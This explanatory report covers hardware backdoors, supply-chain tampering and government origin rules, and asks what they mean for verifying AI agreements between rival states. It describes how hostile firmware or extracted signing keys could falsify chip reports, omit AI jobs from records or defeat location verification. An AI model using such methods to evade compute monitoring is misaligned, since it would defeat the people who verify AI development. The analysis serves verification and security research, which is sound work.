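# Government fears of hardware backdoors and what they mean for verifying AI systems

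## What a hardware backdoor is and why it matters to AI verification

A hardware backdoor is a function deliberately hidden in a chip, a circuit board or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) that lets someone bypass the owner's control. Governments, including those of the United States and China, have said that computing equipment from a rival may contain backdoors. Some have adopted origin rules, such as those in US procurement, which ban equipment based on who made it, without testing it.

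The largest AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, and many proposals for checking what an AI developer does with them depend on truthful reports from the chips themselves. A government that fears a chip contains hidden functions may not trust what the chip reports about an AI system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the governments of the United States and China could each verify that the other is keeping to a bilateral agreement on AI. Scher and Thiergart expect the main attempts at cheating to come from well-resourced states, and a state can tamper with far more of a computer's production than an ordinary criminal can.

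### Who could alter an AI server

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define an accelerator as a circuit board that carries an AI chip, memory and other components. They define an AI server as an enclosed unit of accelerators and supporting chips. They doubt the security of AI chips and of the other high-performance chips in the same cluster, especially the general-purpose processors, so a hidden function could be in one of those other chips. Most of the research on who could alter a chip concerns hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to its circuitry.

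Chip production begins when a company decides what the chip should do and describes its circuits in a specialised programming language. A disloyal engineer could add a backdoor at this stage, and so could the company itself, on its own initiative or on orders from its government. Baker and colleagues observe that research on tampering often assumes a dishonest manufacturer or assembler rather than a dishonest designer. A dishonest designer makes inspection harder, because the inspector must check the design itself for backdoors as well as confirm that the finished chip matches it. The designer can usually also sign firmware updates, and might publish false performance figures.

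Designers buy parts of the circuit as ready-made blocks called IP (intellectual property) cores. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) assumes that the buyer knows only what goes into such a block and what comes out. The vendor can therefore add circuitry the buyer didn't order. The same paper also treats the contractors who add test circuitry as untrusted, since they have access to the whole design. Test circuitry lets engineers see and control the inside of a chip, which makes it a good place to hide a backdoor.

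Design software then turns the written description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them, and the netlist into a physical layout. *TPAD* (2015) lists malicious design tools among the means of attack, because they can change a circuit without the designer's knowledge. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, point out that these tools rely on outside code for tasks such as solving equations and reading files, and that an attacker could corrupt that code without the toolmaker's involvement and wait for it to spread. They combine kinds of software attack with stages of chip design to classify 717 possible attacks, which are not observed incidents. They rated 60 of these highly feasible and carried out three on an open-source tool chain. Designers can check for changes with equivalence checking, which compares the netlist with the description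 it came from, but the checker is also software, and an attacker who corrupts it can conceal the change.

A foundry is a factory that manufactures chips, often to another company's design. Once it receives the layout, the design team has no control over the chip, as *SALSy* (2023) notes. A layout usually has some empty space, where a dishonest foundry can add circuitry. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) rates changes at this stage as much harder to detect than earlier ones. Part of the reason, according to *TroLL* (2023), is that the designer has no netlist of the altered circuit, only the chips that come back, and so has little choice but to test them. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes an attack on AI hardware in which a foundry or block vendor tampers with the multiply-accumulate unit, which does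 most of an AI chip's arithmetic. The aim is for the unit to pass the designer's final tests, wear out early, and then introduce errors while the chip is running a trained model.

Packaging plants enclose the finished silicon, together with its memory in the case of AI chips, and could also make changes. The board assembler, who comes next, can do harm without access to the chip's design by soldering on an extra component. *Parameters Differentiating the Characteristics and Security of Military Information Systems* (2016) distinguishes a hidden function made of separate components on a circuit board from one made of transistors inside a chip. The defence in *TPAD* guards against dishonest design tools and foundries, but it works only if the people who assemble the system are honest.

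Firmware has its own supply chain. Manufacturers of embedded devices combine their own code with code from other firms, according to *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023), and any of those firms could change how the device behaves without altering the hardware. Carriers, warehouse staff and distributors then hold the finished server for days or weeks. Any of them could tamper with it, as could an intelligence service that gains access to the shipment.

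Someone can also tamper with hardware after it is installed, and *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) includes this period among the points of threat. Technicians replace boards and load updates for years. In AI verification, the owner is also a suspect at this stage, because an AI developer controls the building where its servers stand and may want them to produce false records. If the developer alters its own machines to deceive an inspector, the result is not a backdoor, because nobody has bypassed the owner's control, but the inspector still has to guard against it.

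### What counts as a backdoor

The definition of a backdoor has three parts: the function is hidden, someone put it there on purpose, and it bypasses the owner's control. A hardware Trojan need not meet all of them. It consists of a trigger (the condition that activates it) and a payload (what it does once activated). *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) uses the same division. If the payload gives an outsider access, the Trojan is also a backdoor. A Trojan that only makes a circuit wear out early is not a backdoor, because it gives nobody access. Backdoors in firmware leave the circuitry unchanged, so they are not hardware Trojans.

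Some authors use "backdoor" for the designer's own work and "Trojan" for an outsider's. New Electronics' *Trojans aren't restricted to the software domain* comes close to this distinction when it describes chips that behave as if they had Trojans in them, although authorised designers had put backdoors there intentionally. Usage varies, though, and *TroLL* lists a rogue designer among the people who insert Trojans. A definition by function is useful because investigators can apply it before they know who was responsible, which is usually the point at issue in a dispute between governments.

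An implant is a component or altered firmware that someone adds to finished equipment, for example during shipping. The term describes how it got there. Many implants are backdoors, because people usually plant them to gain access.

Accidental flaws are much more common than deliberate backdoors. Hashmat and colleagues distinguish weaknesses that arise by accident, through bad practice or faulty outside code, from deliberate intervention in a trusted tool. An intruder can exploit either kind. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's own count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in the most security-critical technologies of Intel and its competitor AMD. A backdoor differs from a flaw in being intentional, and examining a chip under a microscope can't reveal intent. A designer who wanted a deniable backdoor would have good reason to make it look like a mistake.

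Undocumented debugging functions are harder to classify. Engineers build in commands for diagnosing faulty chips and often leave them out of the manual. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) accept that such commands exist in JTAG, a standard test connection, but say that their purpose is not to bypass a device's security. They call what they found in a family of programmable chips from Actel (later Microsemi) a "backdoor", using a dictionary definition of the word as an undocumented way to get access to a computer system or its data. New Electronics cites the same finding in a discussion of backdoors that it says are usually debugging aids meant to stay secret. The two descriptions are compatible, because a debugging command is a backdoor when it overrides the device's security without the owner's knowledge, even if the engineer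 who wrote it only wanted to save time in the laboratory.

Remote management is not a backdoor in the strict sense if the manufacturer discloses it, because a backdoor must be hidden. Servers commonly contain a small separate controller that lets an administrator restart the machine or reinstall its software from another city, but the manual describes this controller and the owner holds the passwords. A kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner disable a device, is likewise a backdoor only if it is hidden. Governments do not always make this distinction, as the dispute over the H20, a chip from the American designer Nvidia, shows.

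### Terms for checking an AI developer's claims

The prover makes a claim about its AI activity, and the verifier checks it. Baker and colleagues borrow these terms from computer security. In their usage, the prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. The claims concern the models, data and code that the prover has used. The verifier might rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into AI chips or servers to report on or limit their use. One example is location verification, which checks that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. The verifier can also use re-execution, running part of a logged computation again to see whether the log is true.

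Firmware runs before any other software on the device. Manufacturers often burn the earliest part of it into read-only memory, which nobody can alter electronically afterwards, while later parts can be updated. Firmware matters for verification because, as system software, it can constrain what a chip does for as long as the chip runs. Suitable firmware could therefore record every AI job, but hostile firmware could leave selected jobs out of the record.

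A signing key is a secret number stored in a chip that the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public number can confirm that a message came from a device with the secret number and that nobody has changed it since. A thief who copies the secret number can sign any message. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem for location verification. In the scheme they describe, a chip answers signed queries from servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. Someone with the extracted key could answer from anywhere. A manufacturer that installs the keys might also keep copies, so Baker and colleagues list secure key generation among the problems that an untrusted supplier creates.

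The root of trust is the part of a device that the user must trust because every other security check depends on it. In secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, each layer of code checks the next before handing over control, but nothing checks the first layer. If that layer is malicious, it can conceal its own alteration, so Baker and colleagues suggest physically stripping down a sample of chips and scanning the memory that holds the code. They also warn that when a root of trust has a published design, a verifier would have to confirm that the published part controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

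In remote attestation, a device sends a signed report about its own state, such as which software it is running. The device computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of that software and signs it, and the verifier compares the hash with that of the approved version. The signature shows which key signed the report, but the hash's accuracy depends on the circuits and firmware that computed it.

### The argument from hidden functions

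Put together, the fear of hidden functions and the reliance on chips for evidence yield an argument against verifying AI claims between rivals:

1. States can place hidden functions in hardware they make or handle, and some would.
2. A buyer cannot reliably rule them out.
3. Checks on a rival's AI activity rest on hardware that one side or its ally made.
4. No independent check can make up for that.

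Therefore rivals cannot verify claims about AI.

The premise about states covers both ability and willingness, which need different evidence. A laboratory demonstration is evidence of what is possible, but evidence of willingness has to come from what governments have done. The premise about buyers concerns doubt, so it can be true even of a chip with nothing hidden in it, as long as the buyer has no way of knowing that.

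Which side distrusts the hardware depends on who made the chips. If a Chinese data centre runs chips of American design, an American verifier has some reason to trust their reports, but the Chinese owner has reason to fear that the reporting function also spies or could shut the machines down. If the chips are Chinese, the owner is comfortable, but the American verifier cannot tell whether the reports are true. An agreement would need both governments to be satisfied with the same machines.

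Proponents of verification disagree most directly with the premise that no combination of independent checks would be enough. Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers, only one of which relies on security features inside the AI chips. The others are taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They believe states could eventually verify compliance by these means, though the technical ones still need substantial research.

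Baker and colleagues do not require certainty for verification, and mention that a verifier might regard 90 per cent confidence as sufficient. The argument refutes them only if hidden functions keep a verifier's confidence below whatever level the agreement requires.

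## What governments have said and the rules they made

The US government worried about who made its chips long before its disputes with Chinese technology companies. In 1990 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, set up a laboratory to supply chips to the defence community. The chipmaker National Semiconductor ran the laboratory, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy* (2025). Over the next fifteen years much of the commercial chip industry moved to Asia, and the Pentagon had to decide whether it could rely on factories it did not control.

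### From trusted factories to measured assurance

The best-known early statement of the fear is *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. According to Defense Industry Daily's summary, the Board warned that the shift to overseas fabrication could expose the military's most critical circuits to sabotage. The Board also judged that nobody could make a chip trustworthy after fabrication, because neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering would reliably reveal an alteration. According to Erwin, in *Global industrial trends spell doom for defense*, the Pentagon might also soon be unable to buy the chips at all, because the remaining American manufacturers saw the military as an undesirable customer.

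The public evidence was about the opportunity to tamper with chips. Foreign factories made them, and a single F-35 fighter could contain several hundred or more than a thousand, according to estimates in Defense Industry Daily. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Cohen (2007) went a little further and said that studies by IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, had identified "plausible instances" in which the threats were real. Cohen could not describe these instances in an open hearing, and used counterfeiting, which is usually done for money, to illustrate how tampering might work.

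The Pentagon tried to solve the problem by approving chip factories. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the Pentagon and the NSA created an office in 2004 to secure access to trustworthy chips, and that office began the Trusted Foundry programme with an IBM contract. A Pentagon agency then accredited more suppliers. The National Academies also say the office was founded in 2006 as a result of the Board's 2005 report. If 2004 is right, the programme was already under way when the Board reported. In 2012 the Pentagon required the use of trusted suppliers for critical custom-designed chips.

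Under this system a buyer trusts a chip because it came from an approved plant. The weakness became obvious in 2015, when IBM handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. By then the most advanced commercial production was in Taiwan and South Korea. A second task force considered whether the Pentagon should own a factory and rejected the idea as too expensive, according to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Cyber Supply Chain* (2017), recommended a strategy for using advanced commercial factories that did not depend only on trust, and research into tools for defending against supply-chain attacks.

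In its 2018 budget request, the Department of Defense therefore asked for money to develop other ways of assuring trust, so that it could buy state-of-the-art commercial chips. Officials later called the approach "quantifiable assurance". The buyer assumes that any factory might be compromised and collects evidence about the particular chip, such as checks on the design files, production records and laboratory tests on samples. In 2022 the NSA published guidance of this kind for programmable chips, with more checking required where a subverted chip could do more harm. The approach is slower and more expensive than using a list of approved plants, but it can produce information about a chip from a supplier the buyer does not trust.

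### Bans on named companies

In October 2012 the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee published the results of an investigation into Huawei and ZTE, the two largest Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. They argued that China had the means, opportunity and motive to use such companies for malicious purposes, and that Chinese law would oblige the companies to help. Their public evidence was mostly that the companies had given incomplete answers about their ties to the Chinese state and the Communist Party. The committee also cited unnamed American firms that had noticed odd behaviour in the equipment, and put further material in a classified annex. It had not tried to review particular products for vulnerabilities. Huawei had offered to submit its equipment to independent testing, but the committee doubted that testing one version of a product would reveal much about what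 the company later delivered and updated. It recommended that government systems exclude both companies' equipment and urged private operators to buy from other suppliers.

Congress turned the recommendation into law in 2018 with Section 889 of the annual defence authorisation act. As Mondaq's *Section 5949* explains, Part A stops federal agencies from buying certain Chinese telecommunications and video-surveillance equipment, and Part B stops them from contracting with firms that use it. The law covers Huawei, ZTE, the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. It exempts telecommunications equipment that cannot redirect or read users' data. This exemption is unusual in this body of law because it depends on what a device can do, but an agency can still ban a device without examining it.

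In May 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency on the ground that foreign adversaries were creating and exploiting vulnerabilities in information technology. It gave the Commerce Department power to block purchases of technology from suppliers under an adversary's control. The order named no company or country and described no incident. It told the Director of National Intelligence to assess the threat within 40 days. The Commerce Department issued its first outright ban under these powers in 2024, on antivirus software from the Russian firm Kaspersky.

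A separate 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, lets agencies exclude individual suppliers. The Department of Homeland Security used it in July 2026 to remove products of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek from civilian agencies. Its stated reasons, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), were possible data transfers to China, intelligence collection and exposure to malware. Two months later a divided federal appeals court upheld an order under the same law against Anthropic, an American AI developer that had tried to restrict how the government could use its models. A court in California had blocked a parallel order under a different statute. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) explains that the appeals court held that a supplier can be a supply-chain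 risk without any hostile or malicious intent. An official finding of "supply-chain risk" is therefore not evidence that anyone has tampered with a product.

By January 2020, British inspectors had examined Huawei's products for a decade and reported poor engineering. That month the government decided to limit Huawei's share of the country's 5G mobile networks. In July it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. It said this was because new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, so British inspectors could no longer vouch for future products.

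### The proposed rule on Chinese semiconductors

These early bans concerned finished equipment. In September 2022 Senators Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn proposed extending Section 889 to products that contain chips from three Chinese companies, according to Mondaq. The companies are Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry; ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes working memory; and Yangtze Memory Technologies Corp (YMTC), which makes flash memory for storage. Congress passed a version of the proposal that December as Section 5949 of the next defence act. The ban starts on 23 December 2027.

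Agencies need detailed regulations to apply such a law. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which sets purchasing rules for the whole federal government, writes them. It asked for advice in May 2024, received 18 responses and published a proposed rule on 17 February 2026.

In that proposal, the FAR Council (2026) gives the clearest official American statement of the fear of hardware backdoors. It writes that adversaries have numerous opportunities to introduce hardware backdoors, malicious firmware and malicious software into a semiconductor during production, and that the difficulty of finding and reducing these risks "grows exponentially after integration" into a product. It is plausible that the difficulty grows, because an inspector can test a loose chip by itself, while a chip on a finished board shares its connections with many others and runs firmware from several companies.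 But the council gives no measurement to support "exponentially", and elsewhere in the same document it writes only that finding the risks after integration can be difficult.

The council does not cite a backdoor in any of the three companies' products. It cites a White House supply-chain review that listed malicious insertion as a risk, a survey of chip firms about their security worries, and eight major ransomware attacks on the industry in 2022. Ransomware attacks on a chipmaker's office computers don't show whether its chips contain hidden circuits.

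The law bars agencies from buying electronic products or services that include the companies' chips. For critical systems, chiefly those used for intelligence and military command, it also bars them from buying electronic products that use other products containing the chips. One of the council's examples is a ground station that controls a drone with a banned chip inside. The National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* (2026) points out that the law is narrower than Section 889 in one respect, because it lets contractors keep using the chips in their own businesses. The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce can add companies connected to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but they had added none by February 2026, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Government Contracts (2026).

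The council would apply the ban to even the smallest purchases, with several exceptions. Agencies can keep equipment they already own and continue buying spare parts for it that contain the banned chips. Commercial products with no alternative source get an extra year, to 23 December 2028. The ban exempts most commercial services, but not information technology or telecommunications. An agency head can grant waivers of up to two years at a time if no affordable substitute exists and the waiver would not endanger critical national security interests.

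A company bidding for a contract would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into who made the chips in its products. It could search suppliers' websites or a planned Commerce Department list. If those gave no answer, it would ask its suppliers, which would make the same inquiry and certify the result. The company could rely on their certificates unless it had reason to doubt them, and would not need an independent audit. The council considered asking for documentary proof, such as a list of every component in a product, but decided against it because of the cost and because few electronics firms keep such lists. In *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless says it thinks the inquiry is more burdensome than those under comparable rules, which do not make contractors pass the duty down to suppliers.

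A contractor that discovers or suspects a banned chip in something it has supplied would have to report it within 72 hours, even if an exception applies. The law allows up to 60 days. The council chose the shorter period because it resembles the deadlines in other security rules and because early warning gives the government a better chance to limit the damage. Contractors that report in time are protected from civil liability, but those that built the product themselves must also make a documented effort to find and remove the chips.

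The council estimates the cost at $1,859 million over ten years, before discounting, with $530 million of it in the first year. The largest item is $193.6 million for contractors to read and understand the rule, at four hours each for about 550,000 registered firms. Inquiries account for another $138.5 million in the first year, when about 45,900 contractors and 229,500 suppliers would have to make them. The estimate includes no money for examining chips for hidden functions. The council says threats must be dealt with during production, but the rule takes effect at the point of sale and requires the name of the manufacturer.

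Congress set a deadline of 23 December 2025 for a final rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *Don't Let the Chips Fall Where They May* (2024). Public comment on the proposal closed on 20 April 2026, and no final rule appears to have been issued by early December. The statute itself sets the date the ban starts, so a late rule would give contractors less time to prepare but would not postpone the ban.

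Starting 1 January 2027, a similar law bars the Pentagon from buying printed circuit boards from China. The Pentagon was still asking for comments on how to apply the ban in July 2026, when *War Department Seeks Input on DFARS Rule for Printed Circuit Boards* (Jamison, 2026) described a draft rule that stressed traceable manufacturing and cybersecurity.

### China's measures

Chinese authorities have adopted similar restrictions, usually with less explanation. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review. It said the products had relatively serious security problems that put critical infrastructure at risk, but did not say what the problems were. It told operators of that infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. The regulator had opened the review less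 than six months after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and many observers saw the decision as retaliation. Without technical details, nobody outside the Chinese government can tell whether the reviewers found a hidden function, an ordinary flaw or nothing.

The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that Chinese purchasing guidelines would phase out Intel and AMD processors from government computers. Under the guidelines, agencies were to choose "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems, and a state testing centre had published a list of 18 approved processors, all from Chinese companies. Companies seeking approval had to submit their development documents and code, according to the newspaper, so the process involved some inspection. But the most important criterion was how much of the design and production took place in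 China, so a foreign chip could do badly even if inspectors found no problems in its code.

In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body close to the regulator, accused Intel of building backdoors into its processors and called for an official review. It cited frequent vulnerabilities and the Management Engine, a small separate processor inside Intel's chips that runs beneath the operating system. Intel documents this component's existence and has fixed several flaws in it, but the association published no demonstration that Intel or the US government had used it against Chinese customers. Unlike the Micron decision, the association's statement was not binding.

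The measure closest to AI is a Chinese instruction that Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources. Chinese authorities had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete were to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The reported instruction covered all foreign AI chips, regardless of who made them or what an inspection might find. The Chinese regulator had summoned Nvidia that July over alleged backdoors in the H20, and the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which leaders had agreed to attach to the defence bill by December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

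### What origin rules are worth as evidence

Apart from measured assurance, most of these measures are origin rules, which depend on who made a chip. Section 5949 bans SMIC chips whether or not anyone has tampered with them, but it allows a chip that someone altered at another company's factory or a server that someone opened during shipping. The Trusted Foundry programme also selected chips by supplier, but it used a list of approved suppliers rather than banned ones.

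An origin rule can still be a sensible precaution if a buyer cannot inspect chips reliably and can get similar ones elsewhere for a little more money, and if the supplier's government might have reason to interfere. But that is true whether or not anyone has found a backdoor in the supplier's products, so a ban gives outsiders very little evidence of whether one exists. Governments may know more than they publish. The instances Cohen did not describe and the House committee's classified annex could contain proof or only further suspicion, and nobody without access can give them much weight.

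Rules that restrict hardware by country of origin are good evidence that governments doubt they can rule out tampering. The House committee expressed this doubt when it rejected testing as a solution. The rules are much weaker evidence that a state has placed hidden functions in hardware it sells.

Origin rules also give rivals no way to check each other's AI activity. A buyer with doubts about SMIC can switch to another foundry, but a verifier has to check machines that the other side already owns and runs. If each government rejects the other's chips on origin alone, neither country can supply chips that both will accept. A supplier in a third country might help, but the most obvious candidate for advanced chips is Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which depends on American military support.

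The Pentagon's measured assurance is a better starting point because it relies on evidence about the particular chip. But the Pentagon checks chips for itself, as a customer that can demand documents and refuse delivery, which a foreign inspector could not do. There is also no accepted standard for judging the result. Brackett (2026) warns in *Supply chain* that policies on AI infrastructure will stall because governments and companies have no agreed criteria for calling it trusted.

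### The objection that the rules are trade policy

Critics often suspect that these rules use security as a pretext for protecting domestic industry, and the official texts lend some support to that suspicion. Mondaq's *2023 NDAA Tightens Controls On Chinese Semiconductors In Government Contractor Supply Chains* lists the aims of Section 5949 as national security, less dependence on China, economic security and fewer chip shortages. Only the first concerns backdoors. In July 2026 lawmakers asked the Commerce Secretary to ban all imports of Chinese memory chips and to press allies to do the same, after reports that Apple and other companies wanted to buy them. *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China* (Shilov, 2026) reports that they cited risks to national, economic and supply-chain security together. The Pentagon's restriction on Chinese circuit boards takes effect on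 the same day as one on rare-earth magnets, which cannot contain backdoors. China's list of approved processors guarantees a market for its domestic firms.

Letting agencies keep existing equipment also fits the objection. A government that had found a backdoor in YMTC's memory would be unlikely to let agencies keep buying spare parts that contain the same memory.

Defenders of the rules can reply that dependence on Chinese suppliers is itself a security problem. RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article in favour of the Pentagon's bans, notes that China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 and cut off sales to American defence firms in 2025. A country can do harm by withholding parts, without tampering with them. Section 5949 is also odd for a protectionist law, since South Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese chipmakers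 can take over the sales Chinese firms lose as freely as American ones can. The exception for existing equipment may reflect the cost of replacing it.

The reply refutes the claim that security is only a pretext, but it does not distinguish the fear of backdoors from the fear of shortages. The same ban would address either fear, so the number of products Washington or Beijing has banned does not show how seriously they take the possibility of hidden functions.

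## Proven tampering, unproven accusations and mistakes

The premise that some states would place hidden functions in hardware depends on what governments have actually done, because bans are poor evidence for it. In a handful of cases, an agency's own records, the manufacturer or the attacker has confirmed that someone deliberately altered equipment. Other accusations rest on unnamed sources, and nobody has made the device public. In a third group of cases, anyone can buy and examine the product, but experts disagree about whether a function is a backdoor, a debugging aid or bad engineering.

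### Documented tampering

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it from 1970. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation, draws on a 96-page internal history that the CIA completed in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008.

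The tampering began before the purchase. In the mid-1960s Crypto was moving from mechanical gears to electronic circuits and needed outside help. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw that a circuit could appear to produce an endless stream of random characters but repeat itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The NSA then designed all the inner workings of the H-460, an electronic model Crypto released in 1967. From then on the company made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else.

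The NSA still had to intercept messages from the rigged machines and break the code without being given the keys, but the weakness made this much quicker, sometimes cutting the work from months to seconds. The weakness functioned as a backdoor because it was hidden and deliberate and let outsiders read what the owner meant to keep secret, although Miller reserves the term "back doors" for cruder methods. At times in the 1980s, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines. The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, and the CIA carried on alone until 2018.

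The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the country's intelligence services, confirmed the main points in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). It accepted the CIA history as authentic but found mistakes in the history's account of Switzerland. The committee interviewed 32 current and former officials and obtained secret Swiss files, which showed that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto and that the company exported weak machines.

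The Swiss files also contain a rare account of investigators looking for a backdoor that existed. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research and development told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and the office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. It took until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. The office found a mismatch between the machine's logic circuits and the user documentation, but concluded a year later that it could neither prove the tampering nor conclusively rule it out.

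The police tried again in 1994, after Iran imprisoned a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying. They questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company, and only two could report any alleged manipulation. In their final report in 1995, the police admitted that they had failed to identify the real owners. Swiss intelligence knew who the owners were but told the police that it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind the company.

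The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation believes that Crypto never sold weak machines to the Swiss government. Swiss officials could check the machines they bought and influence the design, which the committee thinks is possible only with a supplier that develops and makes its equipment in Switzerland. Because Crypto sold secure machines to some customers and weak ones to others, finding no weakness in one country's machines did not show that another country's were secure.

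The NSA also tampered with equipment made by companies it did not control. In *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, an NSA manager describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers on their way to a target and took them to a secret location. There they installed "beacon implants", which would later contact the agency over the network, then repacked the equipment and sent it on. The manager describes these operations as some of the most productive by the NSA's hacking unit.

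One target was the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which had ordered network devices for its internet backbone. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a review of the Snowden documents on supply chains, reports that one of the beacons called back several months after delivery. The NSA found that it had also gained access to the national mobile phone network and could collect records of whom subscribers called and where they were. In another operation, which an internal review described in 2013, the agency intercepted equipment from a manufacturer in China that was meant for a network carrying classified phone calls.

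A photograph in the newsletter shows NSA employees opening a box from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. The security specialist Schneier (2015) reports in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* points out that the document contained no information about specific Cisco products, so customers could not tell from it which models to check.

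In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published the NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008), a catalogue of the agency's implants. Most of the implants for servers, firewalls and routers alter the firmware. One changes the startup code of certain Dell servers so that the code can install spying software each time the server is switched on. An operator with no technical training could load this implant from a USB stick during an interception, or the agency could install it remotely. Another implant combines altered startup code with a small piece of added hardware that communicates by radio. If the server's owner removes the NSA's spying software, this implant lets the agency reinstall it.

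The catalogue gives a status for each item, which helps separate what the NSA had done from what it was only able to do. The NSA described a firmware implant for Cisco firewalls as widely deployed and one for Huawei firewalls as deployed. It listed an implant for Huawei routers only as ready for use, and others as still under development. *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Der Spiegel's finding that nothing in the documents suggested the manufacturers had helped. A backdoor in a Huawei firewall could therefore be the NSA's work rather than Huawei's.

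In another case, tampering certainly occurred, but it is unclear who was responsible. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American company, announced that it had found unauthorised changes to the software of its NetScreen firewalls while reviewing its own code. One change let anyone who knew a hidden password log in as an administrator. Another let a well-informed eavesdropper decrypt traffic that customers had sent through a private network. The earlier change dated from 2012, and Juniper has not publicly said who made either one.

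The deadliest known case of hardware tampering used hidden explosives rather than a backdoor. On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded within minutes of each other, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. Dozens of people died and thousands were injured. Two months later Israel's prime minister acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation. The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said a Hungarian firm had made them under licence, but the Hungarian government said the firm had no factory in the country. Reuters reported that someone had hidden a thin sheet of plastic explosive between the cells of each battery, without the metal parts that would show up on an X-ray. Hezbollah had run the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing.

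The pager operation was sabotage through the supply chain, and the explosive destroyed the pagers without giving anyone access to them. It is still strong evidence that a state will set up a false supplier to get altered devices to an enemy, and that a suspicious buyer can inspect the devices and miss the alteration.

### Accusations without a published specimen

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for tiny malicious chips to be added to motherboards for Supermicro, an American server company, during manufacture in China. Bloomberg said the affected customers included Apple, Amazon and more than two dozen others. The chip supposedly connected to the server's remote-management controller. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources, including six current and former national security officials.

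The companies quickly issued unusually specific denials, which The Intercept collected. Apple said there was no truth in the claim that it had found such chips, Amazon said the inaccuracies about it were hard to count, and Supermicro said that neither its customers nor an outside auditor had found any. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt the companies. Two experts named in Bloomberg's article, one of them the hardware security trainer Joe FitzPatrick, said publicly that they were sceptical. Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

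In February 2021 Bloomberg published a longer account based on interviews with more than 50 people. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had found altered startup code on thousands of servers in 2010, that attackers had reached Intel's network in 2014 through a Supermicro update site, and that the FBI had later warned companies about added chips. Supermicro called the article a mixture of inaccurate allegations. Intel confirmed only that it had dealt with a problem in another company's software on two machines, without harm to its network. The incident Intel described would be a software attack, which needs no added chip.

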